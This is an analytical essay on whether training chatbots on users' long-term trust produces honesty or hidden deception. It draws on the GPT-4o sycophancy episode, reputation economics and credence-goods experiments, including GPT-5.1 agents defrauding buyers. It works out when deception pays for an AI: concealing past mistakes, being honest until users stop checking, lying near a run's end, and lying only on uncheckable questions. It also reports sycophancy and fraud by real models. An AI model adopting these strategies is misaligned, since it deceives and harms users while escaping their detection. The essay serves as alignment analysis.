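# Optimizing for Lasting User Trust: Why It Can Select for Hidden Deception Instead of Honesty

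## Training a chatbot on its users' reactions

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on how people respond to them. A company can turn a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers, a return visit the next morning or a cancelled subscription into a score, and train the chatbot to increase it. The simplest method scores single replies. When an assistant talks to the same person for months, the company can set a more ambitious target and reward the assistant for earning that person's lasting trust. This is appealing because people tend to stop trusting those who lie to them. Whether such a reward would produce an honest assistant, or one whose dishonesty goes unnoticed, depends on what users can find out.

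### Policies, rewards and horizons

A chatbot produces its replies using a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next reply given the conversation so far. A *reward* is a number that scores what the policy produced, and *reinforcement learning* is the family of methods that adjust the policy to raise the average reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this training for ChatGPT. Engineers fine-tune a base model on a broad set of ideal responses written by humans or existing models, then start reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes the high-scoring responses more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. Training combines several signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour.

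It matters who supplies the ratings. A paid rater can follow written guidelines, spend ten minutes checking a claim, and has no stake in the answer. A user often takes only a second or two to judge advice about their own marriage or business plan, and asked because they didn't know the answer. But users do know what they wanted, and there are vastly more of them. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Wall Street Journal) that OpenAI trained on head-to-head comparisons that ChatGPT showed to its users millions of times a day. Staff called the approach LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". One person who worked on the model told the reporters that the method was to train a language model to copy the users' preferences, then put that copy into the algorithm and maximize its score. The chatbot is then trained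 against a prediction of what users would click.

A comparison between two replies ignores whatever happens next week. A reward for lasting trust would add up over time. If r₀ is the reward this week, r₁ the reward next week and so on, training would maximize the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the *discount factor*, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a reward gets for arriving one period later. It sets the *horizon*, meaning how far into the future the reward counts. With γ at 0.5 per week, a reward ten weeks away counts for about a thousandth of one today. With γ at 0.95 it counts for about 60 per cent.

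A toy case shows why people hope that optimizing for long-term reward will favor honesty. Suppose frank answers earn a reward of 1 every week indefinitely, while flattery earns 1.2 a week for three weeks, after which the user tires of it and leaves. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, flattery has the higher discounted total, 2.1 to 2. At γ = 0.95, frankness does, 20 to about 3.4. But if the user never tires of the flattery, it earns more than frankness at every value of γ.

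### What a company can count

A company that wants to reward a chatbot for earning trust can't measure trust directly, so it has to choose a proxy. Ratings are easy to collect in large numbers, but they record only how an answer seemed to a user at the time. They don't reflect what the user learns later, and they leave out users who never rate answers.

Return visits cover a longer period and can be recorded without the user's cooperation. But people also return out of habit or loneliness, or because the assistant holds two years of their notes, while someone who leaves satisfied with a complete answer looks like a lost user. Companies usually judge a change with an *A/B test*, which gives the new version to a sample of users and compares them with the rest. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024), a paper on the software that suggests videos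 or products, argues that these tests may yield false conclusions because users join and leave the system over time.

Subscription renewals involve money, but they happen only once a month or once a year, and they depend on the price, an employer's purchasing decision and the inertia of automatic payment as well as the assistant's conduct. Whether users follow the assistant's advice is the closest measure of reliance, but the company can't observe much of this, and the measure doesn't distinguish good advice from bad.

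All four signals measure *perceived trust*, which is how far a user believes and relies on an assistant, rather than *trustworthiness*, which is how far the assistant deserves that reliance. A financial adviser, for example, might put a client's $100,000 into a fund that returns 4.5 per cent a year after charges, when an equivalent cheap fund would have returned 6 per cent. After twenty years the client has about $241,000 instead of about $321,000. But the money has more than doubled and the adviser always returns calls, and the client has renewed every year and recommended the firm to a brother. The adviser would score perfectly on all four signals throughout the twenty years.

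### Deception that nobody intends

Here, *deception* means behaviour that systematically causes false beliefs and persists because it raises reward. *Manipulation* means influencing a person's beliefs, wants or choices by bypassing or exploiting their judgment. It can consist entirely of true statements, such as a well-timed reminder of something the person fears. *Sycophancy* means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. These categories overlap. Telling someone that a hopeless business plan is excellent is sycophancy, and it is also deception if they believe it and such answers persist because they raise reward.

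This definition of deception leaves out intent because selection by reward can produce deception without it. If a model reviewing business plans mentions a fatal flaw half the time, purely by chance, and users give higher ratings to the reviews that omit it, each update makes the omission a little more likely. After enough updates, the model hardly ever mentions the flaw. Nobody planned to mislead, and neither did the model, so a search for a hidden plan would miss this deception. Hoverflies evolved wasp-like stripes in the same way, without intent, because birds left the stripier flies alone. A model that can reason about its own reward might also deceive on purpose, and the definition covers that case too.

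### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The best-known real case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI rolled out over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's post-mortem, the update combined changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

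Before launch, offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test material, generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh those impressions against the evaluation and A/B results, and it went with the results. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that people who got this version, known internally as HH, were also more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. Return visits, which bear directly on lasting trust, thus favored the same version as the thumbs ratings.

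Once everyone had the update, OpenAI's most vocal users hated it. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and on Monday it began fully reverting to an earlier version, which took about a day.

The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Fortune, guessed that flattering answers probably win side-by-side comparisons but that users hate constant flattery. If Piper is right, the mistake was scoring replies one at a time. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gave a similar first diagnosis. It blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily.

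That hope fits less well with what happened after users forced HH out within days. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, whose responses it described as more balanced, and made it the default again for hundreds of millions of people. Yet Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among the updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had himself called too sycophantic. Through that spring and summer, some users talked to ChatGPT for hours every day while it endorsed their delusions. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot; nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't establish how much the training on feedback contributed, and Schechner and colleagues report OpenAI's position that the causal role of AI in such crises remains unsettled. But the cases do show that serious harm can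 accompany daily use, and a metric based on return visits would count those users as successes.

### Selection after training

User reactions can also shape a model without entering the training reward. Daniel Paleka makes this argument in *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them*, starting from OpenAI's remark that the A/B testers had liked the April update. Chatbots change often, and Paleka counted five announced updates affecting his own use of ChatGPT in October 2025 alone. A company that follows industry practice releases an update to everyone only if its metrics improve in an A/B test. Paleka reasons that these metrics are probably retention and engagement, because whether users achieved their goals is harder to measure and less directly tied to quarterly earnings. The updates then act like random mutations, in that those that keep users survive and the others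 disappear, whatever the engineers intended. The process also resembles reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1, where a change to the weights is kept only if it improves the objective.

Making a model more useful helps keep users, but it is hard, and Paleka lists easier ways. A model could leave misconceptions uncorrected or add a follow-up question to an already complete answer. It could also say "I don't know" less often so that users don't try a competitor, or recommend a paid upgrade when a rival offers the same feature for free.

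The guess about metrics is right for OpenAI at least. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important metric there. The argument is weaker on how strong the pressure is. Paleka concedes that a yes-or-no decision carries only one bit of information per update. He did not expect such tests to have played a major role in shaping models up to then, though he thought OpenAI's purchase of the A/B testing company Statsig in September 2025 might be a sign of change. One bit can still matter when the behavior already exists. In April 2025, training had already produced flattery, and the A/B test result helped it get past the people who had doubts.

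### What laboratories say they optimize

OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly reject engagement for its own sake. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) plays down time spent and clicks as measures of success, but says the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes returning as a sign that the product is useful. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published in January, says that OpenAI does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and puts user trust ahead of revenue. OpenAI's public rulebook for model behaviour, the *Model Spec* (2025), commits the company not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. A commentary on the rulebook, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), says OpenAI intends to optimize responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial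 time-on-site".

A company could keep all these promises and still reward its chatbot for return visits or long-term satisfaction. Concluding that the chatbot is useful because users come back is the same inference the adviser's client makes.

Commercial pressure encourages companies to use such signals more. In a December 2025 memo, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". An OpenAI spokeswoman told Schechner and colleagues that the company balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing. Advertising gives OpenAI another reason to keep people coming back. The University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) raised the question of whether voluntary safeguards will hold once advertising becomes central to the business. By May 2026, OpenAI was planning to extend its advertising pilot to five more countries.

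Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats the matter as one of character. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to avoid sycophancy, and to avoid fostering engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to for the real value they get and not out of compulsion. This describes the behaviour Anthropic wants, which training may or may not produce. Anthropic has also studied conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic check found sycophancy in 9 per cent of them overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality, subjects on which a user has few ways of checking an answer (quoted in Willison, 2026). On scenarios that OpenAI designed, its models' compliance with its own rulebook rose from 72 per cent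 for GPT-4o to 87 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Rewarding an assistant for keeping a user's trust over months would arguably remove the deceptions that users catch but leave the rest, because the reward falls only when the user notices a deception and blames the assistant for it. The hope behind using such a long horizon is that lies eventually come out, so honesty would earn the most reward.

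## When repeated use makes deception unprofitable

People who talk to the same assistant every week have many chances to catch it deceiving them. Optimizing for their trust over a longer period could therefore plausibly stop at least one dishonest habit.

### The case for honesty

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a recommendation system that can raise a user's engagement by showing clickbait. The user then becomes disillusioned with the recommendations, and later engagement falls. If the system optimizes only one step ahead, it always chooses clickbait, even if it plans again at each step, because it ignores the later fall. Clickbait is no longer the best choice when the horizon is long enough to include that fall. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

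Part of the appeal is that nobody needs to define clickbait or pay people to label examples. The user's later behaviour penalizes clickbait, and could also penalize kinds of dishonesty that the engineers never thought of.

AI safety researchers have taken this idea to its extreme in a thought experiment about a "trust-maximizer", a very capable system whose only goal is to maximize the total trust that adults place in it over time. Its proponents argue that trust takes a long time to build and that a single exposed lie can destroy it. Trust based on lies therefore becomes harder to maintain the longer it lasts, whereas an honest system can maintain trust indefinitely. On this view, people still lie because they usually want trust only temporarily, as a means to something else. A swindler, for example, needs it only until the money arrives. A system whose goal was trust itself would never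 stop needing it. It might even promote education and fight disinformation, since both would help people recognize that it was honest.

One of several objections was that a system could win trust quickly by lying and then kill everyone before the lies came out, freezing its ratings at their peak. The proponents replied that they meant total trust over time, which would stop growing once everyone was dead. But they accepted a narrower concern, that a system still learning could get stuck in a bad strategy because every small change lowers its score, even though a very different strategy would score higher.

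Another critic objected that a system can game any measure of trust. The proponents replied that gaming the measure would undermine "justified" trust in the long run, and that an honest strategy rules out such gaming. This reply is circular, because the reward depends only on perceived trust, whether or not it is justified. The proponents granted that they had not solved the hard part, defining and measuring trust, and that a system might switch to deception once it became good enough at it.

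Carroll and colleagues explain that a longer horizon reveals the harm of an influence if its bad effects are "eventually reflected by the reward". All of this depends on that condition, which the clickbait viewer's disappointment meets because it shows up in the engagement figures. Carroll and colleagues also warn that a longer horizon can make other kinds of influence possible or worthwhile, such as gradually changing what the user wants, and conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove them all.

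### How unlikely detection has to be

A small calculation shows how much work the condition does. It is an illustration with arbitrary numbers, not a published result.

Suppose a user who trusts the assistant brings it a reward of r every week. A deception adds g to the weekly reward for as long as the assistant keeps it up. Each week there is a probability p, called the *effective detection probability*, that the user notices the deception, attributes it to the assistant and withdraws trust. The user then leaves for good, and the reward from that user drops to zero.

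An honest assistant earns r every week, so with discount factor γ its total is

r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1 − γ)

A deceptive assistant earns r + g in the first week. It earns the same in the second week only if the user failed to catch it in the first, which has probability 1 − p, and in the third only if the user failed twice. Every further week therefore multiplies the expected reward by γ(1 − p), and the total is

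(r + g)/(1 − γ(1 − p))

Deception pays when this exceeds the honest total. Rearranging gives

p < g(1 − γ)/(rγ)

Considering a single week's choice gives the same threshold. Lying this week gains g but carries a probability p of losing everything the user would have brought in from next week on, which is worth γr/(1 − γ). Lying is profitable if g > pγr/(1 − γ).

When r = 1 and g = 0.1, lying yields 10% more than honesty, and the threshold falls quickly as the horizon grows.

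| Discount factor per week | Total reward for honesty | Deception pays if p is below | Average time to detection at that p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 | 10 weeks |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.011 | 90 weeks |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.001 | 19 years |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.0001 | about 190 years |

With a discount factor of 0.99, honesty earns a total of 100. A deception that users have a 1 per cent chance per week of catching earns about 55, so training should remove it. With a discount factor of 0.5, the same deception would earn more than honesty, so the longer horizon helps here, as its supporters hope. But at 0.99, a deception that users have only a 0.05 per cent chance per week of catching, and so take 38 years on average to catch, earns about 105, and training should keep it.

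Longer horizons lower the threshold further, but never to zero. If users have no chance of catching a deception, deceiving them earns 10 per cent more than honesty at every horizon.

The formula doesn't include harm to the user. The client in the earlier example who ended up $80,000 short after twenty years would enter it only through p, which was close to zero because that client never noticed anything. Training would eliminate a white lie that users catch easily before a ruinous one that they can't catch.

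The table also overstates how well long horizons deter deception, because people stop using products for many reasons. If 2 per cent of users leave each week whatever the assistant does, an honest assistant can also expect less future use, and the threshold can't fall below about 0.002 even with no discounting. A company also can't wait nineteen years to see whether a lie is discovered. If it trains on one year of interaction per user and weights every week equally, steady deception scores higher than steady honesty whenever p is below roughly 0.004, and lies that would be discovered in the second year carry no penalty.

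### Noticing, ascribing and withdrawing

The single number p hides three separate steps. The user has to notice that something is wrong, ascribe it to the assistant, and then withdraw trust. If n is the weekly chance of noticing, a the chance that a user who notices blames the assistant, and w the chance that a user who blames it withdraws trust, then

p = n × a × w

With n = 0.1, a = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the product is 0.0005, the value at which deception was worth 105. A user with these values is not especially gullible and spots a problem about five times a year.

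Users don't notice deception when they never learn the truth or have nothing to compare the assistant's answer with. Someone who turns down a job on an assistant's advice never sees the career that would have followed. Omissions are even harder to notice because there is no false sentence to check.

Even a user who sees the damage may blame something else. An investor who loses money on a bad recommendation can blame the market, and a patient who gets worse can blame the disease. Chatbot users can blame themselves for asking the question badly. Reputation makes deception unprofitable only if users seriously consider that they were misled, and if that explanation fits what they saw at least as well as the others.

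One critic of the trust-maximizer pointed out that political leaders often keep their followers after their lies become public. The proponents replied that followers may stop trusting what a leader says but still trust that the leader is good for them. This is a fair account of politics, but it weakens the case for honesty, because a reward based on return visits or renewals would measure only whether the followers stayed. Habit and stored notes also keep users returning after they stop believing what a system says.

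Since the three chances multiply, raising one can help a lot or not at all. Suppose a fact-checking tool made the user in the example notice every time, raising n from 0.1 to 1. Then p would rise to 0.005, and the value of deception would drop from 105 to about 74, well below the value of honesty. But if the user never blamed the assistant, p would stay at 0 even with the tool.

### Loosening the assumptions

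The calculation assumes that deception earns something extra, that it takes no effort to maintain, and that users never forgive it. Each assumption is sometimes false. The calculation overstates the profit from deception if either of the first two is false, and understates it if the third is.

If g is zero, the threshold is also zero, and any chance of detection makes honesty the better policy. For example, an assistant that can fix a bug gains little by pretending to have fixed it, so some incentives to deceive should weaken as assistants get more capable. But users won't welcome bad news just because the assistant is more capable. The return visits in OpenAI's April 2025 test suggest that g was positive for flattery.

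A reward for trust can also give the assistant a reason to conceal past mistakes. Suppose the assistant made a mistake last month, and admitting it would drive the user away half the time. With a reward of 1 for each week the user stays and a weekly discount factor of 0.99, admitting the mistake has an expected total reward of about 50. Concealing it and being honest about everything else is worth about 95 if the weekly chance of discovery is 0.0005. The expected loss from admitting the mistake grows as the reward depends more on keeping this user.

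A false story has to fit everything the assistant says later, and keeping it consistent takes effort and may make other answers worse. If this reduces a weekly gain of 0.1 by 0.06, then at a discount factor of 0.99 lying is profitable only when the weekly chance of detection is below 0.0004, rather than 0.001. Users can also reread their conversations and discover old lies, a possibility the basic calculation ignores by treating a lie that survives the week as safe forever. A single lie that gains 0.1 once and could be discovered in any later week is profitable only if the weekly chance of discovery is below about one in 100,000, a hundredth of the original threshold. These effects are probably the best argument against the view that lying is easy to sustain. They apply much less to omissions and vague encouragement, which need no upkeep and leave little in the transcript for a user to contradict.

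Forgiveness weakens the case for honesty more. Suppose a user who catches a lie stays away for ten weeks, then returns with trust fully restored. At a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold rises from about 0.001 to about 0.0106. Lengthening the horizon no longer helps much, because a detected lie loses at most ten weeks of reward, so the threshold never falls below 0.01. The huge penalties in the table come entirely from the assumption that one discovery ends the relationship.

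Users may also stay but trust the assistant less. If a wary user is worth only 0.2 a week, the assistant has less to lose, and the threshold rises fivefold, to about 0.005. *The Reputation Trap* (Levine, 2021) analyses a similar situation, in which someone with a bad reputation may rationally decide not to invest in a better one because others are too unlikely to find out about the improvement. The same person, starting with a good reputation, would make every effort to keep it. Similarly, an assistant with a sceptical user could have the least incentive to be honest when it needs to repair trust.

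The one-user model leaves out that people talk to each other, which can make deception less profitable. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) observe that an employer's broken promises may leave employees aggrieved and undermine workplace morale. Suppose an assistant tells the same lie to a thousand people, and all of them leave as soon as anyone catches it. At a discount factor of 0.99, the lie is profitable only if each person's weekly chance of catching it is below about one in a million. For a product with hundreds of millions of users, this could be a powerful deterrent.

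If one user discovers a deception, other users will leave only if they hear about it and believe that it applies to them too, which is less likely if the assistant tells each person something different in private. For their loss to discourage deception, the reward also has to count it against the behaviour that caused it. And a company can remove the exposed behaviour and keep its customers, as OpenAI did after the April 2025 update.

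### Building trust in order to spend it

So far the assistant has either lied steadily or never lied, but an adviser can do better by choosing when to lie. The economics paper *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person deciding whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. People can show they are reliable only through their actions, so they become credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. In Sobel's theory, this justifies long-term arrangements without binding contracts, which is close to what supporters of a long-horizon reward want. But the theory also describes when someone benefits from exploiting a reputation they have built.

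In this kind of model, as Morris (2001) summarizes in *Political Correctness*, the bad adviser's interests conflict with those of the person taking the advice, yet the adviser sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and at other times lies to exploit it. Trust-building usually comes early and exploitation later, as Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe in their work on managing intelligence sources. A run of truthful answers is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it looks, since an adviser waiting for the right moment to lie would produce the same run.

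Sobel's result doesn't automatically carry over to AI assistants. An adviser who builds trust and then exploits it wants something other than trust, such as money or a policy decision. A system that wanted only trust would have nothing to gain by exploiting it. This is the trust-maximizer argument again, and it is correct but incomplete, because even in the simple model a system can have reasons to be honest first and deceptive later.

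Temptations to lie vary in size. With a discount factor of 0.99 and p = 0.01, the expected loss from a lie is about 0.99, or nearly a full week's reward. An assistant would tell the truth in ordinary weeks, when lying gains 0.1, and lie in the rare week when it gains 1.5, perhaps because the user is about to decide whether to renew for a year. It would almost always be honest, but its few lies would come when the most reward was at stake.

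People also check less once they trust. Suppose a new user verifies enough answers to make p = 0.01, but relaxes after a year of good ones, so that p drops to 0.0005. These are the two cases worked out above. Steady deception is worth 55 in the first month, compared with 100 for honesty, but 105 in the second year. The assistant therefore does best by being honest until the user checks less. The proponents of the trust-maximizer saw a related danger in growing capability, since deception gets easier with intelligence while honesty takes no special skill. They also noted that switching from honesty to deception is easier than switching back.

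The incentive to be honest also depends on how much of the interaction remains. In the final round of an advice game, the adviser has no future reputation to protect, and Morris solves such a game by working backwards from that round. A training run that scores 52 weeks of interaction also has a final round. With no discounting and p = 0.01, the best policy is honest for 42 weeks and deceptive for the last ten, when too little reward is left to lose for detection to deter deception. A policy can follow this pattern only if something in the conversation indicates how much of the run has passed, and varying the length of runs unpredictably would weaken the incentive to deceive near the end.

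Training can produce such patterns without any plan. For example, it can strengthen a tendency to flatter long-standing users more than new ones because long-standing users punish flattery less.

### Lies that pass for honest mistakes

In Sobel's model, the adviser knows the facts. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends the model to advisers whose private information is unreliable, such as company insiders and financial gurus who make announcements about an asset. When an announcement turns out wrong, the public can't tell whether the adviser lied or made an honest mistake. Opportunists can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out". In terms of p, the user notices the false statement but doesn't attribute it to dishonesty.

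Honest mistakes make occasional lies harder to detect. Suppose an honest adviser is right 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, while an opportunist has equally good information but reports the opposite one time in ten. The opportunist is right 74 per cent of the time. A client who checks every answer and starts out thinking the two types equally likely would need about 285 answers, on average, before the evidence favoured dishonesty by 20 to 1. At three checkable questions a week, that would take nearly two years. If honest advisers never erred, the first lie would expose the opportunist, after ten answers on average.

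Besides giving better answers, more accurate assistants should make lies easier to detect, at least on questions whose answers users can check. If the honest adviser is right 98 per cent of the time and the opportunist again misreports one answer in ten, the client needs only about 27 answers to tell them apart. But an opportunist who can choose would misreport only on questions the client can't check. The client collects no evidence on those, so it makes no difference whether detection takes 27 answers or 285.

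Honest error weakens the penalty for deception in a second way, because users leave honest assistants over mistakes too. If an honest assistant has a 1 per cent chance of losing a user each week, only the extra risk from lying can deter it. At a discount factor of 0.99, deception is still profitable as long as it raises the weekly risk to no more than about 1.2 per cent. If users leave more often over unwelcome truths than over pleasant falsehoods, the risk of losing them discourages honesty instead of deception.

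Morris shows that concern for reputation can make even a well-meaning adviser dishonest. In this model, an adviser is either good, with exactly the same preferences as the person taking the advice, or biased towards one option. In the final round, a good adviser reports honestly and a biased one always recommends the favoured option. Suppose half of all advisers are good and their information is right 80 per cent of the time. A recommendation for the favoured option then raises the listener's confidence in it from 50 per cent to only 60 per cent, whereas a recommendation against it lowers that confidence to 20 per cent.

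In the earlier round, recommending the suspect option damages the adviser's reputation even if the recommendation proves correct, because biased advisers recommend it more often. A good adviser who wants people to listen later therefore has a reason to recommend against that option even when it is the right choice. If the future matters enough compared with the present decision, the advice conveys no information. Similarly, an assistant whose users suspect it of promoting its maker's products could learn to steer them away from one of those products even when it suits them best. A longer horizon would strengthen that incentive by giving later rounds more weight.

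In Morris's model, the good adviser lies in order to be trusted. This contradicts the case for honesty, which assumes that wanting to be trusted makes advisers honest. Morris doesn't conclude that reputation is useless, because it also makes biased advisers tone down their bias and helps listeners tell good advisers from biased ones. Any of these effects can dominate, depending on the parameters.

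## Whether trust follows honesty or the appearance of it

The calculation and most of the economic models assume that a lie does an adviser no harm until someone suspects it. If trust works that way, people should withdraw it when they catch a deception, and should trust a deceiver they haven't caught about as much as an honest adviser. Experiments on repair markets, chatbots and companion apps bear on both predictions. Their results seem to conflict, because deception lowered trust in some experiments and left it intact or raised it in others.

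### Goods that buyers cannot judge

A driver who pays for a new gearbox may never learn whether the old one needed replacing, even if the car now runs perfectly. Clothes and wine are easier to judge, because shoppers can inspect clothes before buying them and judge wine by drinking it. Economists call the repair a *credence good*, a term Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973. Medical treatment and legal advice are also credence goods, as is much of what people ask chatbots for.

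*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) describes three ways for a mechanic to cheat. *Undertreatment* means charging for a repair too small to fix the problem. *Overtreatment* means replacing more parts than the car needs. *Overcharging* means doing the right repair but also billing for work that never happened, such as fitting a new filter. Drivers find out about undertreatment when the car breaks down again, but overtreatment and overcharging are harder to notice because the car works and the bill looks plausible.

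Customers who know more seem to fare better. Dulleck and colleagues cite a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

An experiment with 936 students tested what keeps sellers honest in a laboratory market. Groups of four sellers and four buyers traded for 16 rounds. Each buyer had a small or a large problem, with equal probability, and didn't know which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both kinds. A buyer whose problem was fixed gained 10 points, minus the price. Sellers posted two prices, and buyers accepted or refused before the seller diagnosed the problem, chose a treatment and chose which price to charge. Anyone who didn't trade received 1.6 points.

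The researchers switched four rules on and off in every combination, creating 16 versions of the market. *Liability* obliged sellers to fix the problem. *Verifiability* obliged them to charge for the treatment they actually provided. *Reputation* let buyers recognize sellers they had met before, but not see how those sellers had treated other buyers. *Competition* let buyers choose among the four sellers instead of being assigned one at random.

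After each round, buyers saw their own payoff and could work out from it whether the treatment had failed and what they had paid. But without verifiability, a buyer who recovered and paid the high price couldn't tell an honest bill for a large problem from an inflated bill for a small one.

Buyers traded less after failures they could see. In the markets without liability, reputation or competition, they traded 57 per cent of the time in the round after a successful treatment and 32 per cent of the time in the round after undertreatment. They couldn't recognize individual sellers, so they were withdrawing trust from sellers in general.

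Overcharging didn't drive buyers away. Once liability had ruled out undertreatment, sellers still overcharged 75 per cent of the time when they had the chance, yet buyers traded in 82 per cent of rounds, compared with 45 per cent when no rule protected them. The market realized 84 per cent of the possible gains from trade, compared with 18 per cent without protection. This shows that a market can look healthy, with plenty of returning customers, even though sellers usually cheat when they can. It doesn't prove that the overcharging fooled anyone, because prices were low enough that even a buyer who expected an inflated bill every time usually did better by trading.

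Reputation had much less effect than liability. In the market with no other safeguards, buyers trusted sellers more when they could recognize them, and trade rose from 45 to 63 per cent of rounds. But undertreatment stayed about the same, at 56 per cent, compared with 53 without reputation. The sellers' average profit rose from 2.69 to 3.21 points a round. Buyers averaged 0.75, less than half of what they would have received by never trading. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that reputation may have hurt buyers by making them too credulous.

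Reputation reduced overcharging, which buyers couldn't identify, from 88 to 62 per cent, but it didn't reduce undertreatment, which they could identify. This fits the prediction badly. One possible reason is that buyers could see when a bill was low, even though they couldn't tell whether a high one was justified, so sellers could win repeat business by charging less. Buyers also had little opportunity to learn who was undertreating them. Over 16 rounds, a buyer met each seller about four times, traded with them two or three times, and had a large problem in about half of those trades. Even a seller who always supplied the cheap treatment would therefore have undertreated each buyer only about once.

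Earlier experiments by Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran found that reputation had a large effect. Their game is equivalent to this market if every buyer has a large problem, so that the cheap treatment always fails and buyers detect every cheat. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that this may explain the difference in results. Their own data are consistent with this explanation. When buyers could see which treatment they had received, undertreatment was 60 per cent without reputation and 38 per cent with it. That difference was not statistically significant in a direct comparison, but a regression on all the data also found that reputation worked better against undertreatment when buyers had this information.

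In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) ran the competitive version of this market with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing all eight roles. They simulated 15 markets of 16 rounds for each condition. Some sellers had no stated objective, and others were told to care only about their own payoff, about fairness towards the buyer, or about the total payoff of both. The table compares their fraud rates with the students'.

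| Sellers | Undertreatment: no reputation | Undertreatment: reputation | Overcharging: no reputation | Overcharging: reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, buyers assigned to a seller | 53% | 56% | 88% | 62% |
| Students, buyers choosing a seller | 73% | 64% | 79% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 99.8% | 86.7% | 61.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 100% | 99.4% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 1.7% | 4.6% | 3.8% | 20.6% |
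| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6.4% | 3.4% | 7.1% | 7.0% |

The instruction mattered far more than reputation. With no stated objective, GPT-5.1 undertreated almost every buyer with a large problem, and reputation lowered the rate by only 13 percentage points. Overcharging by the same sellers rose to 100 per cent, but this figure covers only completed trades, so it also depends on which sellers the buyers picked. The sellers decided in advance how they would treat all four buyers, including those who went elsewhere. Across all these decisions, reputation reduced intended overcharging by about 2 percentage points.

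Undertreatment was as visible to these buyers as it had been to the students. They saw their payoffs and a running history of past rounds, and with reputation they could recognize each seller, but they kept buying. When the sellers cared only about their own payoff and had reputations, the four buyers together earned about 55 over the 16 rounds, less than the 102 they would have earned by refusing every trade. Erlei and Meub conclude that the buyers looked mainly at prices and did not discipline dishonest sellers. In the earlier formula, p stays close to zero however visible the fraud is, because the buyers noticed the failure but didn't withdraw.

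The buyers were also language models, so this result is little evidence of how people would respond, and the students did react to bad treatment. The sellers worked only from their instructions and the history of the game, with no training on their profits. But the result is a reason to be cautious about using a language model to stand in for users, because it may tolerate things that people wouldn't.

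### Falsehoods with and without a chance to check

A listener could in principle catch a false factual statement by looking it up. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested what happens when people have only the conversation to judge by. They recruited 3,996 American adults for four experiments, and each participant named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about. A language model then argued for or against the theory. Another AI system fact-checked the theories from the first three experiments and classed 91 per cent of them as false.

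In the first experiment, 1,092 people heard a version of GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory, with its safeguards removed and permission to invent evidence. Belief in the theory, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 13.6 points among those who heard the case for it and fell by 12.1 among those who heard the case against. Before and after, participants also rated their agreement with "I generally trust AI technologies like ChatGPT" on a seven-point scale. Trust rose by 0.52 points in the group that heard the case for the theory and by 0.37 in the group that heard the case against.

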